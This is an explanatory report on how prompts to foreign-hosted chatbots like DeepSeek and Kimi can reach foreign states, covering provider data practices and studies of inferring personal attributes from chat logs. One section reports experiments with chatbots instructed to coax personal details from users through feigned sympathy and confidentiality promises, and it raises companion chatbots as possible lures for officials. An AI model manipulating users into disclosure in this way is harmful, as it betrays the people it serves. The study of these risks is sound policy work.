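# User prompts to foreign-hosted chatbots and national security

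## How a prompt comes under a foreign state's power

A prompt is everything a user sends to a chatbot: typed text, uploaded files, images, voice, and any data the chatbot fetches from the user's connected accounts. Most people use chatbots that run on a company's computers, so that company, the provider, receives each prompt. A chatbot is foreign-hosted if its servers, its provider or the provider's parent company are subject to another state's law, and that state may be able to obtain users' prompts. U.S. officials worry about this with Chinese services, above all DeepSeek, which is run by a company in Hangzhou, while European governments and the Chinese government worry about American services. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, told TIME that the privacy and security concerns about DeepSeek were valid, but that "all of those are present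 in U.S. AI products, too".

Concern about chatbot prompts began with company secrets. In 2023 Samsung and other employers barred staff from using ChatGPT because they feared that source code and internal documents would end up on outside servers. Governments took up the concern in January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 model made its app popular around the world. Italy's data protection authority imposed a ban within 72 hours, and investigations followed in 13 European jurisdictions, according to Christakis's *DeepSeek and the China data question*. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* reports that Taiwan, Australia and South Korea restricted the app on government devices, and that NASA and the US Navy told employees not to use it. Texas, New York and Virginia restricted it by executive decision. Legislators in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills to keep DeepSeek and other Chinese models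 off state devices, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025).

### From the keyboard to the log

When a user sends a prompt from an app or browser, the provider collects the text and its metadata, meaning data about the prompt other than its content. DeepSeek's privacy policy (2026), for example, lists network addresses and unique device identifiers. The prompt is normally encrypted as it crosses the network, so someone monitoring the connection can see its destination, timing and approximate length but cannot simply read it.

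That protection ends at the provider's server. Software there decrypts the message and assembles the model's input, which often contains far more than the user's last message. According to Fedasiuk (2026) in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, a request from an outside program to DeepSeek's servers carries the user's query, background material and often the earlier conversation, up to 100,000 words of it for the company's V3 model.

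Assistants that act on a user's behalf can also send the provider data that the user never typed. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes how this happens. A program called an agent wrapper sends the model the prompt and a list of available tools, such as a calendar lookup. If the model requests a tool, the wrapper runs it and returns the result to the model without notifying the user. A person who asks the assistant to schedule a meeting with two colleagues may therefore also send the provider those colleagues' free hours.

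A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the server uses to compute an answer to the prompt. Answering does not change the weights, so it does not by itself store the prompt in the model. The lasting copy is in the provider's log of prompts and answers, which DeepSeek keeps for as long as the user has an account.

Once a provider has logged a conversation, it may train new models on the log, share it with other companies in its group, or lose it to hackers. A court may also demand the log. Rescorla cites an order that made OpenAI disclose more than 20 million chat logs in its litigation with the New York Times. The log is also the obvious thing for a foreign state to demand, because the provider can hand over past conversations only if it kept them.

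Many older services that handle private matters can work without seeing the contents. Rescorla gives two examples. Nobody expects a video-call company to process what a patient and doctor say to each other. A bank often makes customers log in to its own site to read a statement, so the email provider that delivered the notice never receives the figures. A chatbot, however, cannot advise on an illness or a household budget without the details, and the user has no real way to check what the provider does with them.

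### Four places that may lie in four countries

Four locations matter: where the server is, where the user is, where the provider is legally registered, and where the provider's controlling parent is based. People who ask where their data goes usually mean the server.

Someone in Vilnius who uses DeepSeek's app deals directly with a Chinese company, with no European subsidiary in between. DeepSeek names its Hangzhou company as the party responsible for user data and states that it collects, processes and stores the data in China. Lithuania's data protection inspectorate, the SDPI, warned residents in early 2025 that institutions in a third country might gain access to what they entered. With TikTok, the video app, the concern was the parent company. In 2024 the US Congress voted to ban the app nationwide unless its Chinese parent sold it, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune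 (2025).

A French hearing shows why a server's location does not by itself determine whether a foreign state can obtain the data on it. Microsoft holds data for UGAP, the central purchasing body for French schools, town halls and other public offices. A Senate committee of inquiry into public procurement summoned Anton Carniaux, the head of legal affairs at Microsoft France, for 10 June 2025, according to the French Senate's *Convocation* (2025). Senators asked him to guarantee that the company would never pass this data to the US government without the French authorities' consent. According to heise online's *Not sovereign*, Carniaux could not guarantee that under oath, but added that the situation had never arisen.

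The difficulty comes from section 2713 of title 18 of the US Code, which govinfo reproduces in *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*. It requires a provider that receives a valid demand to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. Storing data on a server in France therefore does not in itself protect it from disclosure if a company under American jurisdiction controls it. The hearing dealt with cloud data in general, not chatbots, but prompts stored with the same company would raise the same question. Carniaux's answer is evidence that such a transfer is legally possible. The hearing's only evidence about actual practice was the statement that no such transfer had happened.

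A state can claim power over what happens on its soil (the territorial principle) and over its own citizens and companies wherever they act (the nationality principle). *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) points out that the host country, the operator's home country and the users' country may all make claims on one data centre. To estimate how often the host and home countries differ, the paper examined a sample of 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which accounted for 48% of the total investment value. Among projects with a reported AI purpose, the American share by value was 56%.

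These numbers are rough. The team worked from public reports up to the third quarter of 2024, used money as a stand-in for computing power, and found no named operator for projects worth 36% of the total. Some of those projects may also have American operators, so the 48% could well be too low. Chinese companies operated 5% by value, which the team thinks is probably an underestimate because information on Chinese projects is scarce. Even so, a government that pays for a data centre at home has a fair chance of having an American company run it.

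Cloud companies sell a partial safeguard called data residency, a contractual promise to store a customer's data in a chosen region. Some vendors will also confine the model's processing to that region. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates such regional processing as deployable now and finds that Amazon, Google and OpenAI, among others, offer it. The paper also cites work that separates territorial jurisdiction from the provider's nationality. A regional setting changes only the territory, so a customer in Frankfurt who picks a German region from an American vendor is still using an American provider.

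Richardson and colleagues stress that a state with a legal claim to data gets it only if it can enforce the claim, the company cooperates, or an agreement between governments helps. The user's own state is often in the weakest position. European data protection law applies to DeepSeek when it offers its chatbot to Europeans, but the company at first denied this, and it still stores their data in China. Italy can block the app, but it has no comparable power over a server in China.

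### The same model in an app, on a cloud and in a ministry

Some models can be used without the developer's own service. The weights of a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT, are secret, and customers can use the model only on computers that the developer controls or approves. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it. DeepSeek and several other Chinese developers publish their models this way. "Using DeepSeek" can therefore mean using the company's service or running its model on computers that DeepSeek does not control.

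In DeepSeek's own app, prompts go to DeepSeek's servers in China. All the concerns about Chinese law apply.

If an American cloud company instead downloads the weights and runs the model in its own data centres, the prompts go to that company. DeepSeek receives nothing unless the cloud company chooses to send it something, and Chinese authorities have no local provider from which to demand the prompts. This removes most of the foreign exposure for an office in Ohio, but an office in Berlin is now exposed to the United States instead of China, because the company holding its prompts is under American law.

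A ministry can also run the weights on its own machines. Christakis concludes that this stops data from flowing to China and removes any exposure to Chinese disclosure laws. Rescorla writes only that local models "greatly reduce" the risks to user data. Some risk remains because the people running the model are often not the people whose data is at stake. With software that transcribes doctor's visits, for example, the patient, the clinic, the transcription company, the model's developer and the company that keeps the health records may be five separate parties. If the transcription company runs its model locally, the developer no longer receives the data, but the transcription company and the record keeper still hold what the patient said. A ministry that buys such a service should ask about each of them.

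Running a model locally also has drawbacks. The strongest open models need specialised hardware, and in July 2026 Rescorla still classed all of the most capable models as closed. A ministry that wants the best available model will usually have to send its prompts to an outside provider.

Prompts typed into an American-branded app can also go to China. Fedasiuk reports that several US developers have built DeepSeek or Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, into their products by sending requests to the model provider's servers there. Users may not know this. DeepSeek leaves it to the developer to tell them, since its own privacy policy does not cover people who use its models through another company's app. Fedasiuk calls the practice common and growing but gives no count, so its scale is unknown.

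The same applies to models from other countries. A Chinese ministry that ran an American open-weight model on its own machines would send no prompts to America. Censorship, propaganda and hidden faults in a model are separate risks. They can persist wherever the model runs, but they don't affect who reads the prompt.

### When a prompt becomes an intelligence exposure

Billions of prompts cross borders, and most would bore any spy. A prompt becomes an intelligence exposure only if it meets four conditions together:

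- it has useful content;
- someone can tie it to a person or an institution;
- a foreign intelligence service can reach it;
- it is worth that service's effort.

A student's request for help with an essay on Napoleon contains nothing useful to a foreign intelligence service, even if it is stored on a server in Hangzhou under the student's full name. A diplomat's draft negotiating position is useful, and if it is pasted into the same app from a foreign ministry's network, it is clearly linked to the ministry. The same draft on an isolated machine at the ministry would be just as useful and as clearly linked, but a foreign intelligence service would have to break in to get it.

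Public argument has concentrated on whether a foreign state can obtain prompts. Fedasiuk writes that fragments of code, business strategy and sensitive communications go "directly into systems accessible to China's security services". The support for this is China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges companies to assist state intelligence work. The law is a good reason to think Beijing could obtain prompts, but it does not show that Beijing has done so. Early reporting on DeepSeek had a similar gap. Feroot, a Canadian security company, found code on the chatbot's login page that linked it to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, and a second set of experts confirmed that the code was there. Neither group observed any data going to China Mobile, according to Fortune.

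Content and identity are harder to judge one prompt at a time. In the 2026 letter ordering DeepSeek's products out of civilian federal agencies, US Secretary of Homeland Security Markwayne Mullin argued that data sent to China, alone or combined with public data, "could produce actionable intelligence on U.S. persons and/or government programs" (Johnson 2026, *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*). A prompt with no name in it may still come from a recognisable network address, or mention a project that only one office runs. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese cybersecurity at Yale, said in Michigan Public's *International regulators probe how DeepSeek is using data* (2025) that such data, in aggregate, can reveal things about a whole population. Many routine questions from the staff of one shipyard might together show what the yard is building, so the test has to apply to collections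 of prompts as well as to single ones.

Effort gets the least attention of the four. Rescorla cites a figure that OpenAI alone was reportedly handling more than 2 billion queries a day in 2025. An intelligence service that could read all of them would still have to find the few that mattered, and it would weigh that effort against its other options. If it already reads a diplomat's email, for example, the diplomat's chatbot log may add little.

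## What people type and what can be deduced from it

What a chatbot log would add to a foreign intelligence service's existing information depends on what people type. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, asked 300 American ChatGPT users what they discussed with it. Of these, 53% named help with their job, 47% health or wellness, 35% personal finances and 13% legal guidance. Yet 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, and respondents as a group considered them more sensitive than email.

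The team also showed each person 30 short scenarios in which someone received their ChatGPT conversations, and randomly varied who the recipient was, where it was based and what it wanted. Respondents disliked most of the scenarios. A recipient in China raised their concern by less than one point on a 100-point scale compared with one in the United States, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The recipient's country worries governments, but people who care little about it may be no more guarded with DeepSeek than with ChatGPT. However, the survey measured opinions about imaginary transfers, not what anyone typed.

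### A thousand donated histories

The largest measurement cited here of what people type comes from Rutgers University. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories and state their age, gender and country. The donations contained 1.24 million user messages. The researchers studied in detail the 1,057 users who had more than ten messages.

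A language model sorted the messages into twenty categories and detected personal information in 34.5% of them. Job and education made up a quarter of these disclosures, habits and lifestyle 19%, mood and personality 12%, and location 11%. Outright statements of age (1.5%) and gender (0.3%) were rare. The typical user disclosed something personal within the first 14% of their history and continued at a nearly steady rate. On average, 52% of a user's disclosures came in the first half of their history.

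The 34.5% is probably too high. The model that sorted the messages had instructions to assume that whatever a user asks about concerns that user, unless the message clearly indicates otherwise, so a nurse's question about a patient's rash could count as the nurse's own health information. In one of the paper's examples, a remark about blocking trackers in the Firefox browser counted as a disclosure of "lifestyle and habits". About 8,000 messages fell into the account credentials category, which sounds the most alarming, but some may come from people who only wanted help logging in.

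### What a model infers from the rest

Readers of a chat log can deduce facts about a user, such as job or location, that the user did not state. This is called attribute inference. To measure it, Zaman and Garimella first used Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, to flag every message in which users described themselves, such as "I am 25" or "As a mother", or stated their religion or ethnicity. They removed those messages. The same model then read the rest of each user's history and guessed the user's age bracket, gender and country, with a short reason for each guess.

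The researchers scored the guesses with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if the model finds most members of a group and is usually right when it assigns someone to that group. They compared Llama with two simpler methods, one that always guessed the largest group and a conventional classifier that used features such as word frequencies and sentence length.

| Attribute | Always guess the largest group | Conventional classifier | Llama 3.3 |
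|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket (four) | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The result for country is strong, but the one for age is barely better than the classifier's. The model identified gender correctly for about 76% of users, but labeling everyone a man would have been correct for 66%.

Country was also the easiest of the three to guess. Brazilians, for example, often write in Portuguese, which is a strong clue. The paper is inconsistent about whether the researchers removed place names before the guessing. If they did not, a question about bus routes in Lagos would have been a strong hint too. The 0.86 figure therefore measures what a model can recover once self-descriptions are removed, and a more thorough clean-up might have lowered it.

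Much of the revealing information appears early in a chat history. The first 5%, about fifty messages for an average donor, was enough for the model to reach an F1 of 0.70 on country and 0.71 on gender. Age took far more of the history, typically 70% in cases where the model settled on the right bracket.

The errors followed stereotypes. The model took technical questions as a sign that the user was a man, and it labelled 165 of the 360 women as men but only 56 of the 697 men as women. It associated technical skill and fluent English with Americans and Britons. It got about a quarter of the Nigerians and nearly half of the Pakistanis wrong, and when it named a country outside the four, that country was the United States or Britain in 113 of 124 cases. It took up-to-date interests as a sign of youth and put none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age group. The pattern of errors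 fits the model's stated reasons, although such reasons are not always the real ones. Anyone using this model to find older women engineers in Pakistan would probably miss most of them.

The study tested only three basic demographic facts, not employers or state secrets, and a provider can usually tell a user's country from the network address anyway. The volunteers were younger, more technical and more fluent in English than their compatriots, and people with secrets to protect are unlikely to sell their chat history to a university. But Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, and an analyst today would have much stronger models.

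Search histories also reveal personal attributes, some of them better than chat logs do. A group of 212 Indian participants donated their ChatGPT logs and their Google and YouTube histories. The ChatGPT logs gave the best guesses of age, education and vote in the 2024 election, while Google searches did better on gender and income, and YouTube searches did better on religion. An intelligence service that already had someone's search history could therefore guess some of these attributes without their chats, though the chats would tell it more.

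### From a profile to a name

Country, gender and age narrow down a crowd without identifying anyone. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to go further using public posts. A team from Purdue University, Alibaba and Nvidia built AutoProfiler, a system that uses four copies of a language model. One plans the work, and another fetches a user's posts in batches of ten. A third extracts personal facts, each with its evidence and a confidence score, and the fourth resolves contradictions before the next batch.

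The system produced about 86 facts per person for 250 pseudonymous Reddit users, who averaged 857 posts and comments each. Some facts came from slight clues, such as one user's worry about fitting into a small sports car, which hinted at their height.

The team then ran AutoProfiler on the Twitter accounts of well-known people, after masking names, places and organisations. GPT-4 named the right person from the resulting profiles 92% of the time. Each profile took about 30 seconds and cost 59 cents, while a human would need roughly an hour. The 92% figure overstates how well this would work on ordinary people, because GPT-4 could use the fact that the target was famous and what it had learned about celebrities in training.

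Ordinary people were harder to name. Du and colleagues took the ten Reddit users whose profiles looked easiest to identify and searched for them on LinkedIn. They narrowed each to fewer than five candidates, but only one to a single match, using location, occupation, education and gender. They had no independent record to confirm that match. One probable match among ten hand-picked users shows that the method can work, but is little evidence of how often it would.

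A chatbot provider seldom needs to identify a user from their prompts, since the account usually comes with an email address or phone number. Doing so matters more when prompts arrive without account details, as they may when another company's app forwards them to DeepSeek. For a named account, inference adds the 86 facts.

A single conversation about an intimate subject can reveal a good deal about a person. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) used simulated conversations because real ones are too private to collect. The study drew 240 profiles from a US health survey and had one model play each person in a chat with another model about that person's troubles. The simulated user had instructions to keep personal details private by default. A model that had not seen the profile then tried to recover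 21 facts about the person from the transcript.

From conversations in which the user spoke about twelve times, it recovered a third of them on the first guess and 41% within three guesses. It guessed an occupation in 108 of the 240 conversations, and its first guess was right in 65% of those. Some of the three-guess successes were guaranteed, because the survey's distress scale has only three levels.

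Wang and colleagues compared their simulated patients' conversations with real counselling transcripts and found that both revealed about nine facts each. The severity of a person's depression was evident in 86% of the simulated conversations and 27% of the real ones, while age was evident in 47% of the simulated conversations and 88% of the real ones. The experiment therefore overstates how much such a chat reveals about mental illness and understates how much it reveals about who the person is.

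### Chatbots built to ask

In all of these studies, users chose what to reveal. A provider, or anyone who builds a chatbot on a provider's model, can also make the chatbot ask users for information. They can do this without retraining the model by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message.

*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) tested how well chatbots can draw out personal details. The study randomly assigned 502 paid participants to one of twelve chatbots, made by combining three open-weight models with four sets of instructions. The first set produced an ordinary chatbot. The second told the model to ask openly for personal details at every turn, and the third told it to help first and then ask. The fourth added sympathy, with the chatbot acknowledging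 the user's feelings, telling short stories about other people's experiences and promising confidentiality. Participants learned the purpose of the study only afterwards.

All three prying versions obtained more personal information than the ordinary one. More than 90% of the people who talked to them disclosed some, compared with 24% of those given a form and offered a more personalised chat in return. The sympathetic version collected less than the two blunter ones, but people trusted it as much as the ordinary version and were no more likely to say they had lied to it. The researchers checked answers against recruitment records and confirmed that 40 participants had given false ones, 33 of whom had talked to one of the blunter versions.

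A foreign operator could use a companion chatbot, an app that plays the part of a friend or romantic partner, as a lure for officials, much as a human agent might befriend a lonely civil servant. The findings of Zhan and colleagues give this worry some support. The sympathetic style gets people to talk without making them suspicious, and a lure that has to last for months needs trust more than it needs to collect a lot of information quickly. It is also cheap to run, since two of the three models were small enough to work without a server.

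The experiment's participants were in a very different position from an official with secrets. They had one short session and no professional duty to keep quiet. They most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country, and less often their health conditions and income. Someone who confides in a companion chatbot every night might disclose far more than the participants did, but an official with security training might disclose far less, and the results cannot settle which effect is larger. An official seems more likely to tell such a chatbot about debts or a failing marriage than about the contents of a classified file. The experiment is not evidence that anyone has built a companion chatbot to extract information from officials.

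### Documents from work

There is less evidence about work material than about personal life. Half of the users told Tran and colleagues that they discussed work, but that could mean anything from polishing a cover letter to pasting in a contract. In the Rutgers histories, about 9% of messages were about jobs and education, with students and employees counted together. Neither figure shows how often people share something their employer would want kept confidential. Security companies publish counts of the source code and documents that employees paste into chatbots, but many of these companies sell software to block such pasting and so benefit from alarming numbers.

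Individual cases help show how official material gets into chatbots. Madhu Gottumukkala became acting head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend US government networks, in May 2025. Most employees of its parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), could not use ChatGPT. According to Gulf News' *Indian-origin US cyber agency chief uploaded sensitive files to ChatGPT*, the agency's information office gave Gottumukkala a temporary exception as part of an effort to explore AI tools.

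That summer Gottumukkala uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT, Politico reported in January 2026. They were not classified but were marked "For Official Use Only", a label the US government puts on sensitive material not meant for the public. The uploads set off several automated security warnings.

CISA confirmed the use but played it down. Hansen reports in *CISA Confirms Acting Director Used ChatGPT Under Short-Term Exception* that a spokeswoman called it "short-term and limited" and said DHS controls were in place. The dates are in dispute. Hansen puts the last use in mid-July, but Politico reported warnings as late as the first week of August.

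Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Gottumukkala on 5 February asking for a copy of every uploaded document and the findings of the department's internal review. He also asked whether anyone had tried to get OpenAI to remove the files. According to Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026), the department moved Gottumukkala to a post at its headquarters later that month, in the latest shake-up at the agency.

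OpenAI is American, so this was not a foreign exposure, though it would have been for a French or Indian official. Gottumukkala had permission, so the case does not quite fit the term "shadow AI", which means staff using AI tools outside their employer's control. Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Chief's ChatGPT Use Reveals 'Shadow AI' Risks* (2026) nevertheless treats it as an example. The department discovered the case because it was watching for such uploads, and might have missed it if an employee had photographed the same pages with a private phone.

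### One prompt and a history of thousands

Uploading a contract exposes all of it, even if the account is new and has no other messages. The valuable information is in the document itself, so the sender can withhold it by deciding not to upload that one file.

A profile grows with the range of subjects that a person raises over months, such as a car one week and a sick parent the next. The length of any one chat matters little. In the simulated mental health conversations, it explained about 4% of the variation in how many facts came out. More text does not always improve the guesses. The Rutgers model placed 94% of the Brazilians correctly after a quarter of each history, but only 81% after the whole history.

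Users find it harder to protect a chat history, because no single message in it looks worth withholding. The Rutgers model worked only from messages it had already judged free of self-description. An automated warning can catch a file marked "For Official Use Only", but a thousand ordinary questions from the same person contain little that would trigger it.

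## What providers collect, keep and train on

Many ordinary questions add up to a profile only if someone keeps them together, and the provider usually does. The main public evidence of how a provider handles prompts is its privacy policy and terms of use. These documents show what the company has reserved the right to do, but outsiders can rarely check what it actually does. Companies also revise the documents often, so each version is good evidence only for its date.

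### What arrives with the question

DeepSeek collects typed text, uploaded files, feedback, chat history and an email address or phone number for the account, according to its policy as quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*. OpenAI's *Korea consent form information* lists more, including images, audio, video and data from connected services. The Chinese and American services therefore collect much the same content.

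Metadata can identify who sent a prompt even when the text does not. The *Kimi Privacy Policy* (2026), last updated on 28 July, states that Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi chatbot, records the phone's model, unique identifiers, list of sensors, mobile carrier and network address, and the time of each visit. A device identifier can link two accounts on the same phone. Some features also collect the clipboard, the user's precise location or a voiceprint. *DeepSeek* (2025), a briefing by the Center for Internet Security, an American non-profit, reports that DeepSeek's policy in early 2025 also listed keystroke patterns or rhythms, which can help tell one typist from another.

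DeepSeek tells users not to enter sensitive personal data, such as information about health or religion. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Terms of Services* (2026), updated on 5 November for users in mainland China, forbids them to enter state secrets. These warnings shift responsibility to users, but the software still accepts whatever they type.

### Agents that read files and mail

Agents, the assistants that act on a user's behalf, collect far more than a person would type. One example is Kimi Claw, which Moonshot announced on 15 February 2026. It builds on OpenClaw, an Austrian developer's open-source software for keeping an agent running all the time. *Kimi Claw*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, describes two versions of the product. In one, the agent runs on Moonshot's computers and the user controls it from a browser tab. In the other, called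 "Bring Your Own Claw", the agent runs on the user's machine, possibly with broad access to files and apps, and connects to Moonshot's infrastructure. OpenClaw add-ons link an agent to services such as Google Docs and the payment company Stripe.

Suppose someone asks such an agent whether a supplier has been paid. The agent searches the mailbox, opens a dozen messages and passes their text to the model. Depending on the model's output, the agent may then also send it an invoice from a folder on the laptop. If the model runs on Moonshot's servers, Moonshot receives all of this as part of the prompt, even though the user typed only one sentence and the supplier's staff may never have heard of Kimi.

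Moonshot AI says that running Kimi Claw locally may require permission to use the device's storage, run in the background and use "accessibility services". These services, which Android phones offer to help people who have difficulty seeing or touching a screen, let a program read what is on the screen and press buttons in other apps. An agent with access to these services could read a message from an encrypted messaging app once the phone had displayed it, despite the encryption.

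IAPS warns that these agents can observe and act on nearly everything a user does digitally, but how much data reaches Moonshot depends on the permissions a user grants and the tasks they set. IAPS did not measure the traffic, and its first recommendation is that US agencies examine it. It also does not say how many people use the product. Agents from American companies raise the same problem for users in Paris or Beijing.

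### What tests of DeepSeek's software found

Researchers can learn more than a policy discloses by taking a provider's software apart. In the best-known test of DeepSeek, Feroot found China Mobile code in the chatbot's web login. *DeepSeek could send sensitive user information to Chinese state-owned telecoms company* (Tau, 2025) reports that the code was heavily disguised and contained links to China Mobile's systems for checking identity. The code also appeared to collect detailed information about the user's device, a technique called fingerprinting that many technology companies use for security and advertising.

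Two academics, Serge Egelman of Berkeley and Joel Reardon of Calgary, confirmed the links for the Associated Press. Like Feroot, they saw no data go to China Mobile when they tested logins in North America, but none of them could rule out transfers for other users. Reardon thought the connection was probably active for some users or some ways of logging in. Neither they nor Feroot examined the mobile app, which most people were downloading at the time.

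DeepSeek's code may have an innocent purpose. Chinese phone carriers sell websites a service that confirms a customer's number at login, and Kimi has a "one-click login" that takes the number from the phone. DeepSeek's code could do the same for China Mobile's customers, but this is a guess because DeepSeek did not answer the AP's questions. The Center for Internet Security called the code a "hidden backdoor", which goes well beyond what the academics confirmed. Their finding concerns login and device data and is not evidence that prompts went to China Mobile.

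NowSecure, an American company that tests mobile apps, examined DeepSeek's iPhone app in February 2025. It found that the app had switched off an Apple protection against unencrypted connections and sent some registration and device data unencrypted. The app encrypted other data with 3DES, an outdated cipher, using a key written into the app, so anyone who took the app apart could recover the key. NowSecure also traced data to servers run by Volcengine, the cloud business of TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

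These faults are serious, but they mostly help someone who can watch the user's connection, such as the operator of a hotel's wireless network. The Chinese government would have less need of them because it could ask DeepSeek for user data. The unencrypted data that NowSecure described was about devices and accounts, so the test does not show that an eavesdropper could read chats. The test covered only one version of the app, and DeepSeek may have fixed the faults since. NowSecure also sells this kind of testing.

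### Where chats are stored and for how long

Like DeepSeek, Moonshot AI stores chats from its chatbot, Kimi, in China. In early 2026 IAPS found a Kimi policy that never mentioned China, but the July version names the Beijing company and discloses that data is stored in China. Since November, Kimi's terms have covered only users in mainland China and directed everyone else to a separate site, kimi.ai. Users abroad contract with a Singapore-registered company, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI Posts Singapore Role to Commercialize AI Technology*, but an undated help page on kimi.ai, Moonshot AI's *Data Usage and Sharing*, lists mainland China as the storage location for their data too.

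*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest comparison of American companies. The Stanford team read 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as they stood in May 2025. Team members coded each one by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's consumer privacy law, and a second member checked the coding. The team concluded that all six companies appear to train on consumer chats by default and that some keep chats indefinitely.

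The evidence for the first conclusion is stronger for some companies than for others. Amazon's privacy policies did not mention AI training, so King and colleagues relied on a notice in the interface of its Nova chatbot, and their table lists Amazon's practice as "not specified". Anthropic belongs in the group only because of a later change. Until September 2025 it trained on consumers' chats only if they had agreed, but in August it announced that it would switch to training unless they refused. The May 2025 documents alone clearly support the conclusion for Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

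The study's table lists Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as keeping chats indefinitely. Its text adds that all six companies appear to keep at least some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks. These statements are compatible because a company can delete most chats on a schedule and keep a few.

The table below compares consumer accounts. The entries for American companies come from King and colleagues. Those for Chinese companies come from the companies' own documents, including DeepSeek's terms of use dated 27 March, which contain its rules on training (DeepSeek, 2026).

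| Service | Date of documents | How long it keeps chats | Trains by default | How to refuse training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February and March 2026 | As long as the account exists | Yes, after removing identities | Setting in the account |
| Kimi | July 2026 | No fixed period | Yes, after removing identities | Request to customer service |
| ChatGPT | May 2025 | Indefinitely | Yes | Opt-out |
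| Claude | August 2025 | Five years, or 30 days after an opt-out | Yes | Opt-out |
| Gemini | May 2025 | 18 months, adjustable to 3 or 36 | Yes | Unclear |

The study's table lists an opt-out for Gemini, but its text reports no clear way to use one. In 2025 the way to opt out was to stop Google from saving chat activity at all, which may explain the inconsistency. The American entries are also older than the Chinese ones. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), for example, dates from 24 August, so ChatGPT's terms for European users may have changed.

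Alibaba's policy for its consumer chatbot, Qwen Chat, also allows the company to use "de-identified user content" to improve its AI models, according to Stanford CRFM's December 2025 *Alibaba Transparency Report*. The report gave Alibaba no credit for disclosing which of its products supply such data.

Opting out of training usually does not shorten the time a company keeps a user's chats. A DeepSeek user who turns off "Improve the model for everyone" has opted out of training, but the chats stay in China for the life of the account. Of the services in the table, only Claude clearly links retention to the training setting. Its retention period falls from five years to 30 days when the user opts out. For someone worried about a foreign intelligence service, the retention period matters more than the training setting, although chatbot companies display the training setting more prominently.

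### Business accounts

Paying organisations usually get better terms. King and colleagues found that American companies typically leave business customers' chats out of training unless the customer agrees, and call the result a two-tier system of privacy. OpenAI also lets organisations choose where it stores their data. *Introducing data residency in Asia* describes this option for businesses and software developers in Japan, India, Singapore and South Korea.

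Two of the three Chinese companies make similar promises to businesses:

- Alibaba Cloud writes that it never trains on the data of customers of Model Studio, its service for developers. It does not save conversations that arrive through the model's API, the channel through which other software sends prompts.
- Qwen Cloud, another Alibaba service, discards prompts once it has returned the answer, but logs metadata such as times and request numbers. One of its products, the Responses API, does store conversations so that a user can continue them.
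- Moonshot promises not to train on the data of Kimi's business plan. Moonshot AI's *Data processing & security* extends that promise to its API, whose data it does not keep "for training purposes". That phrase leaves room to keep prompts for some other purpose.

DeepSeek is the exception, because its terms for developers, last updated on 20 January, include no promise to leave developers' prompts out of training (DeepSeek, 2025). Its general terms, which cover both the app and the API, allow the company to use prompts to improve its technology. A hospital that buys software built on DeepSeek's API could therefore have weaker written protection than one whose supplier uses Qwen's.

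These are providers' promises, and customers have few ways to check them. A provider that promises not to train on prompts may still store them. Some providers sell zero data retention, a contractual promise not to store prompts after the answer is sent.

### Employees, contractors and sister companies

Google and OpenAI both disclose that people review some chats to improve their models, according to King and colleagues, and Google asks users not to enter anything they would not want a reviewer to see. Google keeps reviewed chats for three years by default. It separates them from the user's account, but names in the conversation itself can remain. The study also cites an investigation in which contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta told reporters that they routinely saw identifying information. The reporters identified at least one user from the chats they received.

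Moonshot limits access to employees with a business need but does not define that need. DeepSeek's terms are more specific about automated review. They allow the company to use technical means to examine users' behaviour and to keep a database of the features of illegal content. If DeepSeek suspects a user of breaking the law, it will keep the relevant records and report the matter to the authorities. The company can therefore pass a prompt to officials on its own initiative.

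Companies also share prompts with one another. DeepSeek lets other firms in its corporate group process all the personal data it collects, for purposes that include storage, security and training its foundation models. Its policy does not name these firms. Outside contractors may also handle the data. South Korea's privacy regulator found in 2025 that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to a ByteDance affiliate.

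Moonshot AI tells Kimi users on its help page that it does not share conversations with affiliates unless the user consents, the law requires it or a product feature needs it. But its July privacy policy allows sharing with affiliates and other partners to make software interfaces work. The two statements are consistent only if "product feature" is interpreted broadly.

American services also pass information to other companies. ChatGPT can use details from a user's earlier chats to write web searches, which it sends to an outside search company. A medical condition mentioned once might shape a search months later. Companies other than the app's provider may therefore hold information from a user's prompts.

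### What deletion leaves behind

Most chatbots have a delete button, but their policies contain exceptions. DeepSeek lets users delete their chat history but may keep personal data to meet legal obligations, defend legal claims, handle rule violations or pursue a "legitimate business interest", which includes improving its services. It may also anonymize data instead of destroying it.

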